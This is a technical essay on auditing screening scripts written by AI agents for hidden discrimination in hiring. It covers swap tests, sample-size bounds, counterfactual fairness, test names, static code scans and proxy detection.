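Randomly drawn pairs can miss a rule like R6. Suppose 0.2% of records are night-shift applicants who pass every other rule. Each random pair then has a 99.8% chance of missing R6, and the probability that *n* pairs all miss it is 0.998<sup>*n*</sup>. For 500 pairs this is about 37%, so finding nothing is weak evidence that the script has no such rule. For 1,500 pairs it is about 5%.

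A short calculation shows how much the auditor has learned. Let *p* be the true flip rate. The probability of seeing no flips in *n* random pairs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a test of 500 pairs produces no flips, the flip rate could still be as high as 0.6% under the statistical rule of three. For a company with 20,000 applicants a year, that would be 120 people.

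Themis has its own formula for the margin of error, and it breaks down in exactly this situation. The margin is

*z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*r*),

where *p* is now the flip rate observed so far, *r* is the number of samples, and *z* depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%). Themis stops once the margin is small enough. If it hasn't seen any flips, *p* is zero and so is the margin, so it would stop as soon as it had drawn its minimum number of samples, apparently with no uncertainty at all. In that case, 3/*n* is the figure to report.

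Scripts run so quickly that an auditor can often solve the problem by testing more pairs. A million pairs without a flip lower the bound on the flip rate to three in a million. However, the bound applies only to the kind of records in the sample. If the generator puts "night shift" in a column where real records have "night", R6 will never reject its applicants, however many pairs the auditor runs. Drawing values evenly from a schema can also make eligible applicants scarce. If the schema contains a hundred postcodes, R4 alone removes 96% of the invented applicants before they reach R6. Records of past applicants are more realistic, but a company may have only a few hundred.

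### Values on either side of a cut-off

The code itself shows which values are worth testing. Testers call the practice of choosing values at and just beyond a program's limits boundary value analysis. *GenFair* (2025) uses it to generate fairness tests for language models, together with equivalence partitioning, which divides the inputs into classes that a program should treat alike and takes examples from each. For the example script, the constants in the code suggest these values:

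| Field | Value that passes | Value that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | 3 | 2 |
| Certificate | yes | no |
| Graduation year | 2000 | 1999 |
| Postcode | A1 | any postcode not on the list |
| Longest gap | 12 months | 13 months |
| Shift | day | night |

Two values for each of six fields make 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 base records, and swapping gender in each makes 64 pairs. Exactly one pair flips, the one for a night-shift applicant with passing values in all the other fields. Testing all 64 pairs is therefore certain to find R6, while testing 500 random pairs would miss it more than a third of the time. But the flip rate of 1 in 64 doesn't show how many of the company's applicants the rule affects, because the chosen records don't resemble those applicants. An auditor also needs realistic records to measure that.

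Solar also tests every combination of the values in the task definition. Its seven sensitive attributes have four or five values each, which makes 50,000 combinations before Solar adds the task-relevant fields. Galhotra and colleagues suggest that combinatorial testing could save effort. A common form covers every pair of values instead of every full combination, but it could easily miss R6, which causes a flip only when six fields have the right values at once.

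A tester often does better to start from an applicant who passes and change one other field at a time before swapping the attribute. This takes seven pairs on the example script, and the pair whose shift is changed from day to night exposes R6. The method would still miss a rule that depends on two unusual values together.

### The iTutorGroup applicant

A woman who applied to iTutorGroup allegedly ran a swap test by hand. HR Dive, citing the EEOC's complaint, reports that she reapplied about a day later with a more recent birth date and otherwise identical information, and got an interview. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2023), a law firm's digest of the agency's cases, also presents this as an allegation.

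The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Consent Decree* (2023) settled the case without findings of fact or an admission of wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. According to the decree, the company denied them and also disputed that its tutors were employees. If they were not employees, the federal age discrimination law would not have protected them.

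The two applications were a well-designed test because only the birth date differed, but they couldn't rule out every other explanation. A person might have looked at the second application, or the company might have needed more tutors that day. An auditor who has the script avoids this problem by running it, unchanged, on both records within a second.

One pair also can't show where the cut-off lies. An auditor can find it by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range, and five runs are enough to locate a cut-off between 40 and 70 to the nearest year.

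The official documents differ slightly on the cut-offs. The EEOC (2022) gave them as 55 or older for women and 60 or older for men when it announced the suit, but the decree gives them as over 55 and over 60. In code, this is the difference between `>=` and `>`, which affects how the software treats a woman who is exactly 55. Running the software for women aged 54, 55 and 56 would have shown which operator it used.

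The alleged rule also treated the sexes differently, and the decree forbids the company to screen by sex as well as by age. A swap test can miss the difference between the sexes if the ages are badly chosen. Solar's age bands are under 30, 30 to 44, 45 to 60, and over 60, which a tester might represent with the ages 25, 37, 52 and 65. Swapping ages would expose the age limit, because people of 52 pass and people of 65 don't. But swapping sex would change nothing at any of the four ages, so the software would appear to treat men and women alike. Comparing a woman and a man who are both 57 would reveal the difference.

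Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that, according to the complaint, the software in this case simply collected dates of birth and applied a fixed filter. The case is therefore weak evidence about AI models, although many media reports called it the EEOC's first case about AI discrimination in hiring. However, the alleged filter is much like a rule in a screening script.

### Coverage and search

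Constants are easy to pick out in a script with six rules, but much harder in one with six hundred lines. Branch coverage helps an auditor check whether the test records reach all of the code. An if-statement has two branches, one for a true condition and one for a false one, and branch coverage is the share of all branches that at least one record has taken. The example script's six if-statements have twelve branches. If no test record has taken the true branch of R6, a coverage tool will report the gap, and the auditor can add an invented record of a woman who applies for nights and passes the other rules.

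Full branch coverage doesn't guarantee that swap tests will find every biased rule. In the example, R6 comes last, so any woman it rejects has already passed the other rules and would be accepted if she were listed as a man. If R6 came first, the test covering its true branch could use a woman without a certificate. Swapping her gender wouldn't change the result, because R2 would reject the male version too.

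Coverage can also look complete when it isn't. An agent may filter the whole spreadsheet in a single expression with pandas, a Python library for tables. All six rules are then in one statement with no branches, so a single test record gives full coverage. In that case the auditor has to evaluate each condition separately and check that it was true for some test records and false for others.

Other tools search for flips instead of relying on random sampling alone. *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey with the same short title as Galhotra and colleagues' paper, notes that random generation can have a low success rate. According to the survey, Aequitas (2018) introduced a two-phase search. It first samples at random to find records that flip, then makes small changes to their other fields to find more. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), another survey, reports that Aequitas can also use the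 results to retrain a model so that it discriminates less.

Later tools kept the two phases and changed how they search. KOSEI modifies the second phase, while ExpGA uses a genetic algorithm, which varies and recombines promising records. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) describes ADF, which follows a neural network's gradient, a measure of how its output responds to small changes in the input. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a method that also uses gradients but searches for people for whom the network's outputs form as many clusters as possible when their protected attributes change.

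Not all of these methods work on if-statements. Gradients don't help, because the script's answer jumps straight from no to yes. Aequitas's second phase could map how far R6 extends, but only after its first phase had found a flip by random search, which has the same 1 in 500 chance per record.

The approach of SG, an earlier tool that the ADF paper discusses, is a better fit. It works with path constraints, which are lists of the conditions a record must meet to follow a particular route through a program. To reach R6's rejection, a record must have at least three years' experience, a certificate, a graduation year of 2000 or later, a listed postcode, no gap over twelve months, gender F and the night shift. A solver, a program that finds values to satisfy such a list, can produce this record directly, and a single swap then exposes the rule.

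### Scripts that rank applicants

The tests so far are for scripts that evaluate each record separately. Many scripts instead award points and keep the top 20, or everyone above the 90th percentile, so an applicant's result depends on who else applied. To test these scripts, the auditor has to change one person's record in the full batch, rerun the script on everyone, and see whether that person's result changes.

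Suppose a script deducts 10 points from women and shortlists the best two of four applicants. The table gives their scores in the real batch and in three altered ones:

| Applicant | Points before deduction | Real batch | Only A becomes a man | Everyone becomes a man | Everyone becomes a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (woman) | 90 | 80 | 90 | 90 | 80 |
| B (man) | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 75 |
| C (man) | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 72 |
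| D (woman) | 70 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Shortlist | | B, C | A, B | A, B | A, B |

Changing only A to male moves her onto the shortlist, which exposes the deduction. But if the whole column is changed to one gender, the deduction is hidden. The all-male and all-female batches have the same shortlist, because the script deducts points from nobody in the first and from everybody in the second. Chen and colleagues' algorithm produces these two kinds of dataset. This is harmless for their functions, which judge one person at a time, but it would be misleading for a script that ranks people. Comparing each altered batch with the real one wouldn't solve the problem, because A gets onto the shortlist in the all-female batch even though her record hasn't changed.

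The changed record has to replace the original. If the auditor adds it as an extra row, A competes with herself for a place, and the larger batch may shift a percentile. The record should also stay in the same row, because some scripts break ties by order in the file. When A joins the shortlist, C drops off, but only A counts as a flip because C's record hasn't changed. Testing 1,000 applicants for a two-valued attribute takes 1,000 reruns of the batch, or a million scored records, which is manageable for a short script.

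A shortlist reveals a penalty only for people close to the cut-off. D would gain 10 points as a man but still finish last, so neither the shortlist nor her rank would change. If the script produces scores, the auditor should compare those too. Galhotra and colleagues allow for such outputs with a distance function, which is 0 for identical outputs and up to 1 for different ones. For a ranking, the distance could be the number of places a person moves divided by the size of the batch. Someone who knows the field should judge how large a distance matters, since moving from 3rd to 8th place may be decisive for one job and irrelevant for another.

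### Scripts that call a language model

If a script sends each cover letter to a language model for a grade, the same record may get different grades on different runs. Zheng and colleagues note that differences in software and hardware can cause this even when the model always picks the most probable next word. An ordinary swap test would then show flips that the attribute did not cause. If an applicant passes with probability *q* on each run, two runs on an identical record disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is 18% for *q* = 0.9.

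The auditor therefore has to measure the noise first, by running unchanged records several times and noting how often the answers differ. The next step is to run both versions of each record several times and compare their pass rates. With 100 applicants and ten runs per version, there are 1,000 answers on each side. If every applicant has a pass probability of about 0.9, the standard error of the difference between the two pass rates is

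√(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013.

A gap of five percentage points would be almost four standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance, but a gap of one point easily could be. The auditor should alternate between the two versions in case the provider updates the model partway through the test. The auditor should also check the results for each kind of job, because a preference for women in one and for men in another can cancel out in the average.

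*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for documenting such tests, based on an international software testing standard. Each test case specifies the purpose of the prompt, any earlier conversation, the level of fairness the answers must reach, and the test environment, including the model version and temperature. Setting the required level in advance prevents the auditor from choosing one that suits the results. The paper's framework, CAFFE, detected up to 60% more fairness violations than an existing metamorphic method. But CAFFE compares answers by their similarity in meaning, so the improvement may not carry over to a script that only needs a grade.

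An auditor can often separate the model from the rest of the script by saving the grade the model gave the original cover letter and using it for both versions of the record. Any flip must then come from the rest of the script's code. The model's grading needs a separate test with repeated runs. Random numbers and dates are easier to handle because the auditor can run both versions with the same random seed and clock time.

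## What should change along with a name, gender, age or location?

Changing one field tests only whether the script uses that field directly. Suppose an applicant to the example company was born in 1968, graduated in 1990 and has 30 years' experience. She meets every other rule, but R3 rejects her. If the auditor changes only her date of birth, to 1992, the script still rejects her, and the record now shows her graduating two years before she was born. If the auditor also moves her graduation year by 24 years, to 2014, the script passes her, which reveals R3's effect.

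Changing both fields is a coherent swap, in which the fields that would normally move with the attribute change too. This one is still incomplete, because a 34-year-old can't have 30 years' experience. The table shows what happens as more fields move:

| Version of the record | Born | Graduated | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1968 | 1990 | 30 years | rejected by R3 |
| New date of birth | 1992 | 1990 | 30 years | rejected by R3 |
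| New graduation year as well | 1992 | 2014 | 30 years | passes |
| Less experience as well | 1992 | 2014 | 12 years | passes |
| Ten years younger again | 2002 | 2024 | 2 years | rejected by R1 |

The last row shows why the size of the change matters. The script rejects both the oldest and youngest versions, though for different reasons, so a test that compared only those two would find no flip. Auditors should therefore try several ages.

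Testers can often change an applicant's age without changing their experience by choosing a different base record. A 58-year-old who changed careers and a 34-year-old can both have five years' experience, so that field can stay the same while the dates change. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*. They sent US employers 36,880 invented applications, all from new graduates, which limited the differences in work history.

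Which fields should stay the same depends on which reasons for a difference the auditor accepts. Experience is relevant to the support job, so the auditor holds it constant, while graduation year moves with age. In a fuller spreadsheet, the start date of each job and the date of the certificate would move too. If *q* stands for the fields that stay and *m*(*a*) for the values the other fields would have at age *a*, the test becomes

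*s*(*q*, *m*(*a*), *a*) = *s*(*q*, *m*(*a*′), *a*′).

The ordinary swap test is the special case in which every other field belongs to *q*.

### Counterfactual fairness

The theory behind coherent swaps comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), who proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness* that a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Their formal condition is

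P(*Ŷ*<sub>*A*←*a*</sub>(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*<sub>*A*←*a*′</sub>(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

for every outcome *y* and every possible value *a*′. Here *Ŷ* is the decision, *A* the protected attribute, *X* the other fields, and *U* the background facts about a person that none of the recorded fields influence. The subscript *A*←*a*′ means that the analyst sets the attribute to *a*′ and recalculates everything that depends on it.

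The recalculation has three steps. Suppose an auditor assumes that

graduation year = birth year + 22 + *U*,

where *U* is the number of years by which someone delayed their degree. The auditor first works out *U* from the real record, which gives 1990 − 1968 − 22 = 0 for the applicant above. The next step is to set the birth year to 1992, and the last is to recalculate the graduation year, which comes to 2014. For someone born in 1970 who graduated at 45, *U* is 23, and the same calculation gives 2037. A person born in 1992 who will take a degree at 45 doesn't have one yet, so the auditor has to try a smaller change of age or leave this applicant out.

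An attribute's causal descendants are the fields it influences, directly or through other fields. Kusner and colleagues prove that a decision is counterfactually fair if it uses no descendants of the protected attribute. A decision that uses them will usually fail, unless their effects cancel out. This standard is so strict that R1 would fail along with R3, because experience depends on age. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that some situations call for a version that permits certain descendants. Phenomenal World (2019) describes this approach as measuring the effect along each path from the attribute to the decision and keeping only the effects that the analyst considers fair. An auditor who holds experience constant when changing age is treating age's effect through experience as fair.

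Kusner and colleagues tested their definition on data from 21,790 US law students. One model predicted first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam score, without using race or sex. Its predictions still changed when they altered a student's race and recalculated the earlier grades and exam score to match. Swapping race alone would have changed nothing, because the model didn't use it. Altering sex had little effect, but only because their assumed equations linked sex to scores very weakly.

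The result of a coherent swap therefore depends on the equations behind it. Kusner and colleagues warn that nobody can fully verify such equations, even with experiments on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that the analyst must choose which alternative worlds to consider before a counterfactual question has an answer. That choice is fairly easy for a graduation year, but an audit report should still list which fields changed and why.

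Software testers often use "counterfactual fairness" in a narrower sense. Parziale and colleagues define it as giving the same output for inputs that are identical except for the sensitive attribute. R3 satisfies that definition but violates Kusner and colleagues'. If a supplier claims a script is counterfactually fair, the buyer should ask which fields the supplier changed in its tests.

### Names

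The example script ignores names. A name matters only if a script processes its text or passes it to a language model.

Faults in text processing can affect some ethnic groups more than others. A script might split each name at the first space and reject anyone without a second part, or treat accents and apostrophes as typing errors. It might also delete applicants as duplicates if they share a surname and first initial, which would remove more people from communities where a few surnames are very common. To find these faults, an auditor needs names that differ in form, such as single names, four-word names, and names with hyphens or accents. The duplicate rule takes effect only when two people who share a surname and first initial are in the same batch.

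If a model reads the name, the name matters for what it suggests about the person. *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, a Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative article on research by Prasanna Tambe and others, reports that 11 leading models gave women and racial minorities slightly higher ratings than white men when only names and pronouns differed. The gaps were mostly a few percentage points, and they remained when the researchers changed the prompt or left out the interview transcripts.

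Experiments on human employers have used names in this way for decades. In a 2004 study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025, *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*). To choose the names, Bertrand and Mullainathan combined birth records with a survey of how people perceived each name (Weinberger, 2023, *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*). They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African American names but didn't strike respondents as such.

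A name can suggest class as well as ethnicity. Gaddis (2017) found that people were less likely to perceive Jalen and Nia as Black names than DaShawn and Tanisha. Highly educated Black mothers chose Jalen and Nia more often, while less educated Black mothers chose DaShawn and Tanisha more often. An experimenter who picks the names that signal race most clearly may therefore also be picking names that signal low social class. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) drew on five surveys to reach the conclusion in its title. A name can also suggest age. In *What Age Is in a Name?*, Johfre (2020) notes that earlier studies had tested whether names signalled race without asking what age people associated with them.

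*Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, a 2023 study, reports ratings of 336 first names on 26 personal and social characteristics. The ratings varied widely even among names of the same race and gender. Butler and Homola are more optimistic about using names to signal race, and they defend the method in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*. They used public records and an audit study with many aliases to test whether people respond to the race a name suggests rather than to something else.

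An auditor doesn't have to settle this dispute, but should use more than one pair of names. With twenty names per group, one name's odd association affects the result much less. Auditors can match names on perceived income and education using lists such as the one in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023). In the US, they can also use surnames. About 90% of people called Washington are Black, compared with 75% of those called Jefferson, according to the slides *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Wasow and Sen, 2025).

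*Signaling ethnic-national origin through names?*, a study of how Belgians perceive names, suggests reinforcing the name's signal of origin by mentioning leisure activities or languages on the résumé. But a support desk may need people who speak particular languages. If the auditor changes the applicant's languages along with the name, the script's decision might flip because of a real qualification rather than the applicant's origin.

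### Gender

A record can reveal sex outside the gender column, for example through a title such as Ms or Mr, a reference letter that calls the applicant "she", or a field for maternity leave. A swap test should change all of these along with the gender column. If it changes only that column, it will miss a rule that depends on the title.

An employment gap is harder to adjust than a graduation year, which the auditor can calculate. Gaps are linked to sex, but many women have no gap and some men have one, so the auditor can't calculate what gap a particular woman would have had as a man. Suppose she has a gap of 14 months. R5 rejects both her and a man with the same gap, but it passes a man with a gap of one month. Whether the outcome flips depends entirely on the gap the auditor gives the male version.

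Such a swap shows that R5 can turn a career break into a rejection, which is already clear from the code. The auditor needs data on actual applicants' career breaks to learn whether R5 rejects more women than men, and how many more.

If the spreadsheet records reasons for gaps, the auditor can keep the gap at 14 months and change the reason from parental leave to study or illness. If the outcome changes, the script penalises some kinds of break but not others.

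### Location

The rule often uses location directly. Changing the postcode immediately exposes R4, but it doesn't show which groups the rule harms, because that depends on where members of each group live.

Kusner and colleagues discuss a policing example in which historically segregated housing makes a person's neighbourhood depend on race. A coherent swap of ethnicity should then change the postcode too, but many postcodes are possible. One solution is to draw the new postcode at random from those of applicants in the other group. Suppose that 60% of the example company's white applicants and 30% of its Black applicants live in the listed postcodes. If each white applicant receives a postcode drawn from the Black applicants, about 30% will satisfy R4. The auditor could have got the same figure without a swap, by calculating the share of Black applicants who satisfy R4.

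*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt, 2022) argues that any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, which means that every group has the same selection rate. It also argues that a trivial modification makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the claim that the two are equivalent.

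The two tests can give different results. If a script rejects women who apply for nights and an equal share of men who apply for days, the selection rates could be identical, yet a gender swap would flip the result for everyone affected. Kusner and colleagues cite this kind of cancellation as a reason not to rely on averages. The opposite can also happen, because people choose whether to apply. If a larger share of the women who apply than of the men have the certificate, women will pass R2 more often, even if changing any one applicant's sex would not change their certificate or result.

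### Is there a single thing to swap?

Kohler-Hausmann (2019) raises a deeper objection in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, arguing that nobody can change a person's race or sex and leave everything else the same. If race is a social category, built up through practices such as slavery and segregation, it affects which qualifications people can obtain and how others interpret them, so a tester has no race-neutral credentials to hold constant.

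Kohler-Hausmann gives the example of a man and a woman who apply for jobs with identical résumés and wear identical skirts. They differ in more than their sex, because a skirt has a different social meaning on a man. She accepts that résumé experiments can provide evidence of discrimination, but she thinks they do so because most people agree that applicants with those credentials ought to receive the same treatment, not because the experiment has isolated race.

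Other researchers have tried to define something a tester can change. *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) studies the effect of how other people perceive a person's traits, rather than the effect of the traits themselves. *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) divides race into elements and proposes studying the effect of a racial cue, or of one element that varies within a group. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) have since questioned the common practice of treating the effect of perceived race as the effect of race.

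Weinberger replies that a narrow test can still answer a narrow question. He uses an imaginary society from Kohler-Hausmann's work, in which Royals wear purple capes and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. Putting a cape on a commoner would show whether people on that pavement treat Royals differently, provided that the cape normally identifies a Royal. It wouldn't explain why Royals are privileged. A name on a résumé can work the same way.

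This reply is particularly convincing for a script made of if-statements. Mossé and colleagues note that if someone's race is changed from Black to white on paper but the record still mentions Howard, a historically Black university, that detail takes on a different meaning. A human recruiter or a language model might react to that. The example script can't, because changing the gender field doesn't alter how R5 treats a 14-month gap. A one-field swap therefore shows exactly whether the code responds to that field, but it can't determine which applicants deserve equal treatment, and Kohler-Hausmann's argument still applies to that question.

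Sometimes two reasonable swaps give opposite answers. Weinberger discusses an employer who fires a man for being married to a man. A loan script could similarly reject same-sex couples. If the auditor changes only the applicant's sex, the couple becomes a woman and a man, and the script accepts them. If the auditor also changes the partner's sex, they are still a same-sex couple and the script rejects them. The first test suggests discrimination by sex and the second by sexual orientation, and more testing won't show which description is right. The auditor should report both results.

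Mossé and colleagues offer a way to make these choices explicit. They treat race as a summary of more specific features, much as "red" summarises crimson and scarlet. If a bird pecks at every shade of red, we can accurately say that it responds to red. Likewise, if a model's grades change by about the same amount whether a surname, a university or a club indicates an applicant's ethnicity, the auditor can reasonably say that the model responds to ethnicity. If only the surname has an effect, the auditor should report that instead. Their approach also requires the auditor to list the features that count as part of race, so that others can challenge the list.

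### Flips with a legitimate cause

Some decisions should depend on a protected attribute. If the law sets a minimum age of 18 for a job, a script that passes a 30-year-old and rejects a 17-year-old is working correctly. A script that screens pension claims should also use age, because age determines whether someone is entitled to the money.

Auditors can avoid these false alarms by writing down the expected flips before running the test, with the reason and exact range for each. Here, the script should reject applicants aged 17 and treat those aged 18 and over alike. A rejection at 18 or 20 is then a finding, and the auditor can't invent an excuse for it afterwards. Using only ages above the limit would also avoid the false alarms, but auditors wouldn't notice if the agent had set the limit a year too high or used 21.

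### Impossible records

A careless swap can also produce a false alarm by creating a record that no real person could have. Agents often add checks for bad data. Suppose the script rejects anyone who graduated before the age of 16. An applicant born in 1980 who graduated in 2002 passes. If the auditor changes only her birth year to 1992, she appears to have graduated at 10, and the check rejects her. The script seems to discriminate against younger people, but an applicant born in 1992 who graduated in 2014 would pass.

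Locations can cause the same problem. A script might look up each postcode in a table of distances and reject the applicant if the lookup fails, so an invented postcode would cause a rejection that looks like a rule about location. This is a different fault from R4, but it may still be worth reporting because real postcodes in newly built areas could also be missing from the table.

Bad data can also hide a rule. Some scripts convert an unreadable date to NaN ("not a number"), which marks a missing value. In Python, NaN is never less than 2000, so an applicant with an unreadable graduation date would get past R3.

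The following function shifts a person's age and discards impossible results. It assumes that the auditor has already extracted the birth year from the date of birth:

```python
def shift_age(r, years, this_year=2026):
    new = {**r,
           "birth_year": r["birth_year"] + years,
           "graduation_year": r["graduation_year"] + years}
    working_years = this_year - new["birth_year"] - 16
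    if new["graduation_year"] > this_year:
        return None
    if new["years_experience"] > working_years:
        return None
    return new
```

A shift of 24 years returns nothing for the applicant with 30 years' experience, because someone born in 1992 has had only 18 years since turning 16. It returns a valid record for an otherwise identical applicant with five years' experience, and that record exposes R3.

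Such a filter should remove only impossible records and keep unusual ones. If it discarded everyone who graduated after 30, the test would exclude career changers and late students, whom a crude age rule may treat very differently from other people their age. The auditor should report how many records the filter removed, and log errors and failed data checks separately from rejections by the screening rules.

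## What can be found by reading the code without running it?

A swap test exposes R6 only if the test records include a night-shift applicant who passes the other five rules. Someone who reads the script can find the rule without that applicant, because the word "gender" is in the code. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* also notes that test cases may never trigger all the relevant branches, and gives this as a reason for inspecting programs instead of running them. Static scans range from a text search that takes seconds to proofs that cover every possible applicant.

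### Searching for column names

The simplest scan searches the file for the names of protected columns. An auditor should copy these names from the spreadsheet's header, since a column for sex might be headed `m_f`. The search should match whole words only, because "age" also occurs in "average" and "language". In the example spreadsheet, the names to look for are `gender`, `date_of_birth` and `name`, since a person's name can suggest their sex and ethnicity. The search finds one match, in R6.

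A keyword match shows only that the word appears in the code, possibly in a comment such as "do not use gender". Bui and colleagues object to keyword searches because a machine-learning pipeline can mention a field near the top and drop it before training.

### Protected fields in conditions

A better scan looks for protected fields in the places where the script makes decisions. Python can parse a program into a syntax tree, a structure that separates conditions from assignments and leaves out comments. This function reports each protected field in the condition of an if-statement:

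```python
import ast

PROTECTED = {"gender", "date_of_birth", "name"}

def scan(source):
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source)):
        if isinstance(node, ast.If):
            for part in ast.walk(node.test):
                if isinstance(part, ast.Constant) and part.value in PROTECTED:
                    yield node.lineno, part.value
```

On the example script, it returns line 14 and "gender", which is R6. It would return nothing if the agent had written the same rules as a pandas filter, because a filter has no if-statement. The auditor has to include every construct that can affect the outcome, such as row filters, sort keys and changes to a score.

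Du and colleagues say FairCoder's scoring function is based on abstract syntax trees, but their appendix describes a text search. The function finds each line that mentions a sensitive attribute, extracts the group, and reads the number of points from the next line. If the points differ between groups, the program counts as biased. On 200 programs from eight models, its results matched human labels 96% of the time.

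This works well on FairCoder's tasks because the prompt shows the model a sample function that adds points to a score. On the example script, it would miss R6. The line after R6's condition is `return False`, which awards no points, so women and men would both appear to get zero. The method could also raise a false alarm if a program gives women a point under `if` and everyone else a point under `else`. The `else` line doesn't name a group, so men would appear to get no points under the published algorithm.

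### Following a field through the program

An agent might also write R6 like this:

```python
g = a["gender"]
weight = 0
if g == "F":
    weight = 2
if a["shift"] == "night" and weight > 1:
    return False
```

The syntax-tree scan finds nothing here because neither condition contains the word "gender". Data-flow tracing solves this by marking every variable whose value depends on a protected field. It marks `g`, which is a copy of the field. `weight` is harder to catch because it is always set to a constant, 0 or 2, but the applicant's gender determines which. The tracer must therefore also mark any variable that the script changes under a marked condition. It then reports the last condition, which rejects the applicant.

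The same method also works for derived columns. If a script calculates an age band from the date of birth, saves it as `band_3`, and filters on that column 200 lines later, a tracer can connect the filter to the date of birth.

Tracing also avoids a common false alarm. A company may want its script to count how many women and men it shortlists, and a keyword search would flag the line that reads gender for that count. A tracer can follow the gender field to the monitoring report and show that it never reaches the shortlist. However, tracers usually report any use of a field that might affect the result, so a tracer will probably still flag a script that tests gender but does the same thing in both branches.

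### Proving that a field has no effect

If a tracer covers every way information can move through a script and finds no path from gender to the shortlist, this proves that gender can't affect the result. Security researchers call this property noninterference and use it to show, for example, that a program can't leak a password through its output. A screening script has this property if changing the protected field doesn't change the outcome for any possible record, whereas a swap test checks only the records that somebody tried.

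When a tracer finds a path, a solver can often settle whether the path matters by looking for two records that differ only in gender and get different answers. It would find such a pair for the example script. If the auditor removes R6 and runs the solver again, the solver proves that no such pair exists. This is feasible for a script with a few dozen comparisons, but much harder for a long script that uses many libraries.

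*An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) connects this work with fairness research, so that tools from one field can be used in the other. It calls the property above unconditional noninterference and describes it as the strictest version. A restricted version lets the outcome depend only on stated categories. If a job has a minimum age, the outcome may depend on whether someone has reached it, but not on their exact age. A quantitative version measures how much information about the group reaches the outcome, which helps to distinguish a rule that affects thousands of people from one that affects a handful.

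The example script satisfies noninterference for date of birth because it never reads that column. But R3 screens by age through a proxy, so the proof of noninterference is correct but doesn't rule out age discrimination.

### Why deleting the protected column is not enough

Fairness through unawareness, the principle that an algorithm is fair if it makes no explicit use of protected attributes, has the same weakness. If the company deletes gender and date of birth before the agent sees the spreadsheet, any script the agent writes will satisfy noninterference for both fields, but it can still contain R3, R4 and R5 because the columns correlated with the deleted ones remain.

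*Quantifying Program Bias* (2017) tests whether decision trees, which are sets of nested if-statements, and other small programs treat men and women equally. In simulated populations where the fields were unrelated to one another, every program for which the paper's tool reached a result was fair. With realistic correlations between the fields, many programs were unfair, including several of the decision trees, even though none of the trees reads sex.

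A trained model can make the problem worse. If a company rejected many women in the past, a model trained on those decisions can reproduce them more accurately by penalising long employment gaps, even without a gender column. It can also combine several fields that predict sex poorly on their own but well together.

Deleting the protected attributes also has a drawback, because auditors need them to compare how groups fare. The company could keep them in a separate file, linked by applicant number, and give the agent only the other columns.

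### Finding proxies

A scan can also find proxies if it has a list of their names. A list with graduation year, postcode and employment gap would find R3, R4 and R5, but would miss R5 if employment gap were left off. Which proxies belong on the list depends on the place and the job. Postcodes may reveal ethnicity in a segregated city but very little in a small town. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* leaves proxies out because finding them requires assumptions about each domain.

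Auditors can also use data to look for proxies. They train a model to predict the protected attribute from the other fields that the script reads. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) proposes a test of this kind. It measures the model's predictions by their balanced error rate (BER), the average of the error rates for the two groups. Guessing gives a BER of 50%, even when the groups differ in size.

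Suppose that 20% of the women and 5% of the men who apply have a gap of more than 12 months. A model that predicts "woman" for applicants with such a gap and "man" for the rest misclassifies 80% of the women and 5% of the men. Its BER is 42.5%, so the gap condition alone is a weak proxy for sex. Graduation year would predict whether someone is over 50 far more accurately.

A low BER means that a script could discriminate through these fields. A high enough BER rules out a certain amount of harm, and the proof is short. Suppose a rule passes a share β of women and α of men, and the women's rate is less than four fifths of the men's, so that α > 1.25β. The rule can then serve as a guess about sex, with "man" for everyone it passes and "woman" for everyone it rejects. This guess is wrong about β of the women and 1 − α of the men, so

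BER = (β + 1 − α)/2 < 1/2 − β/8.

If no possible model can get below that threshold, no rule based on these fields can have such an effect. The threshold is 45% for a script that passes 40% of women. For one that passes 5%, it is 49.4%, so close to the 50% expected from guessing that an auditor would need a very large dataset to show that the true BER is higher. The test is therefore least useful for the most selective scripts. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) points out that a classifier that rejects everybody has a BER of exactly 50%, so a high BER alone doesn't rule out disparate impact.

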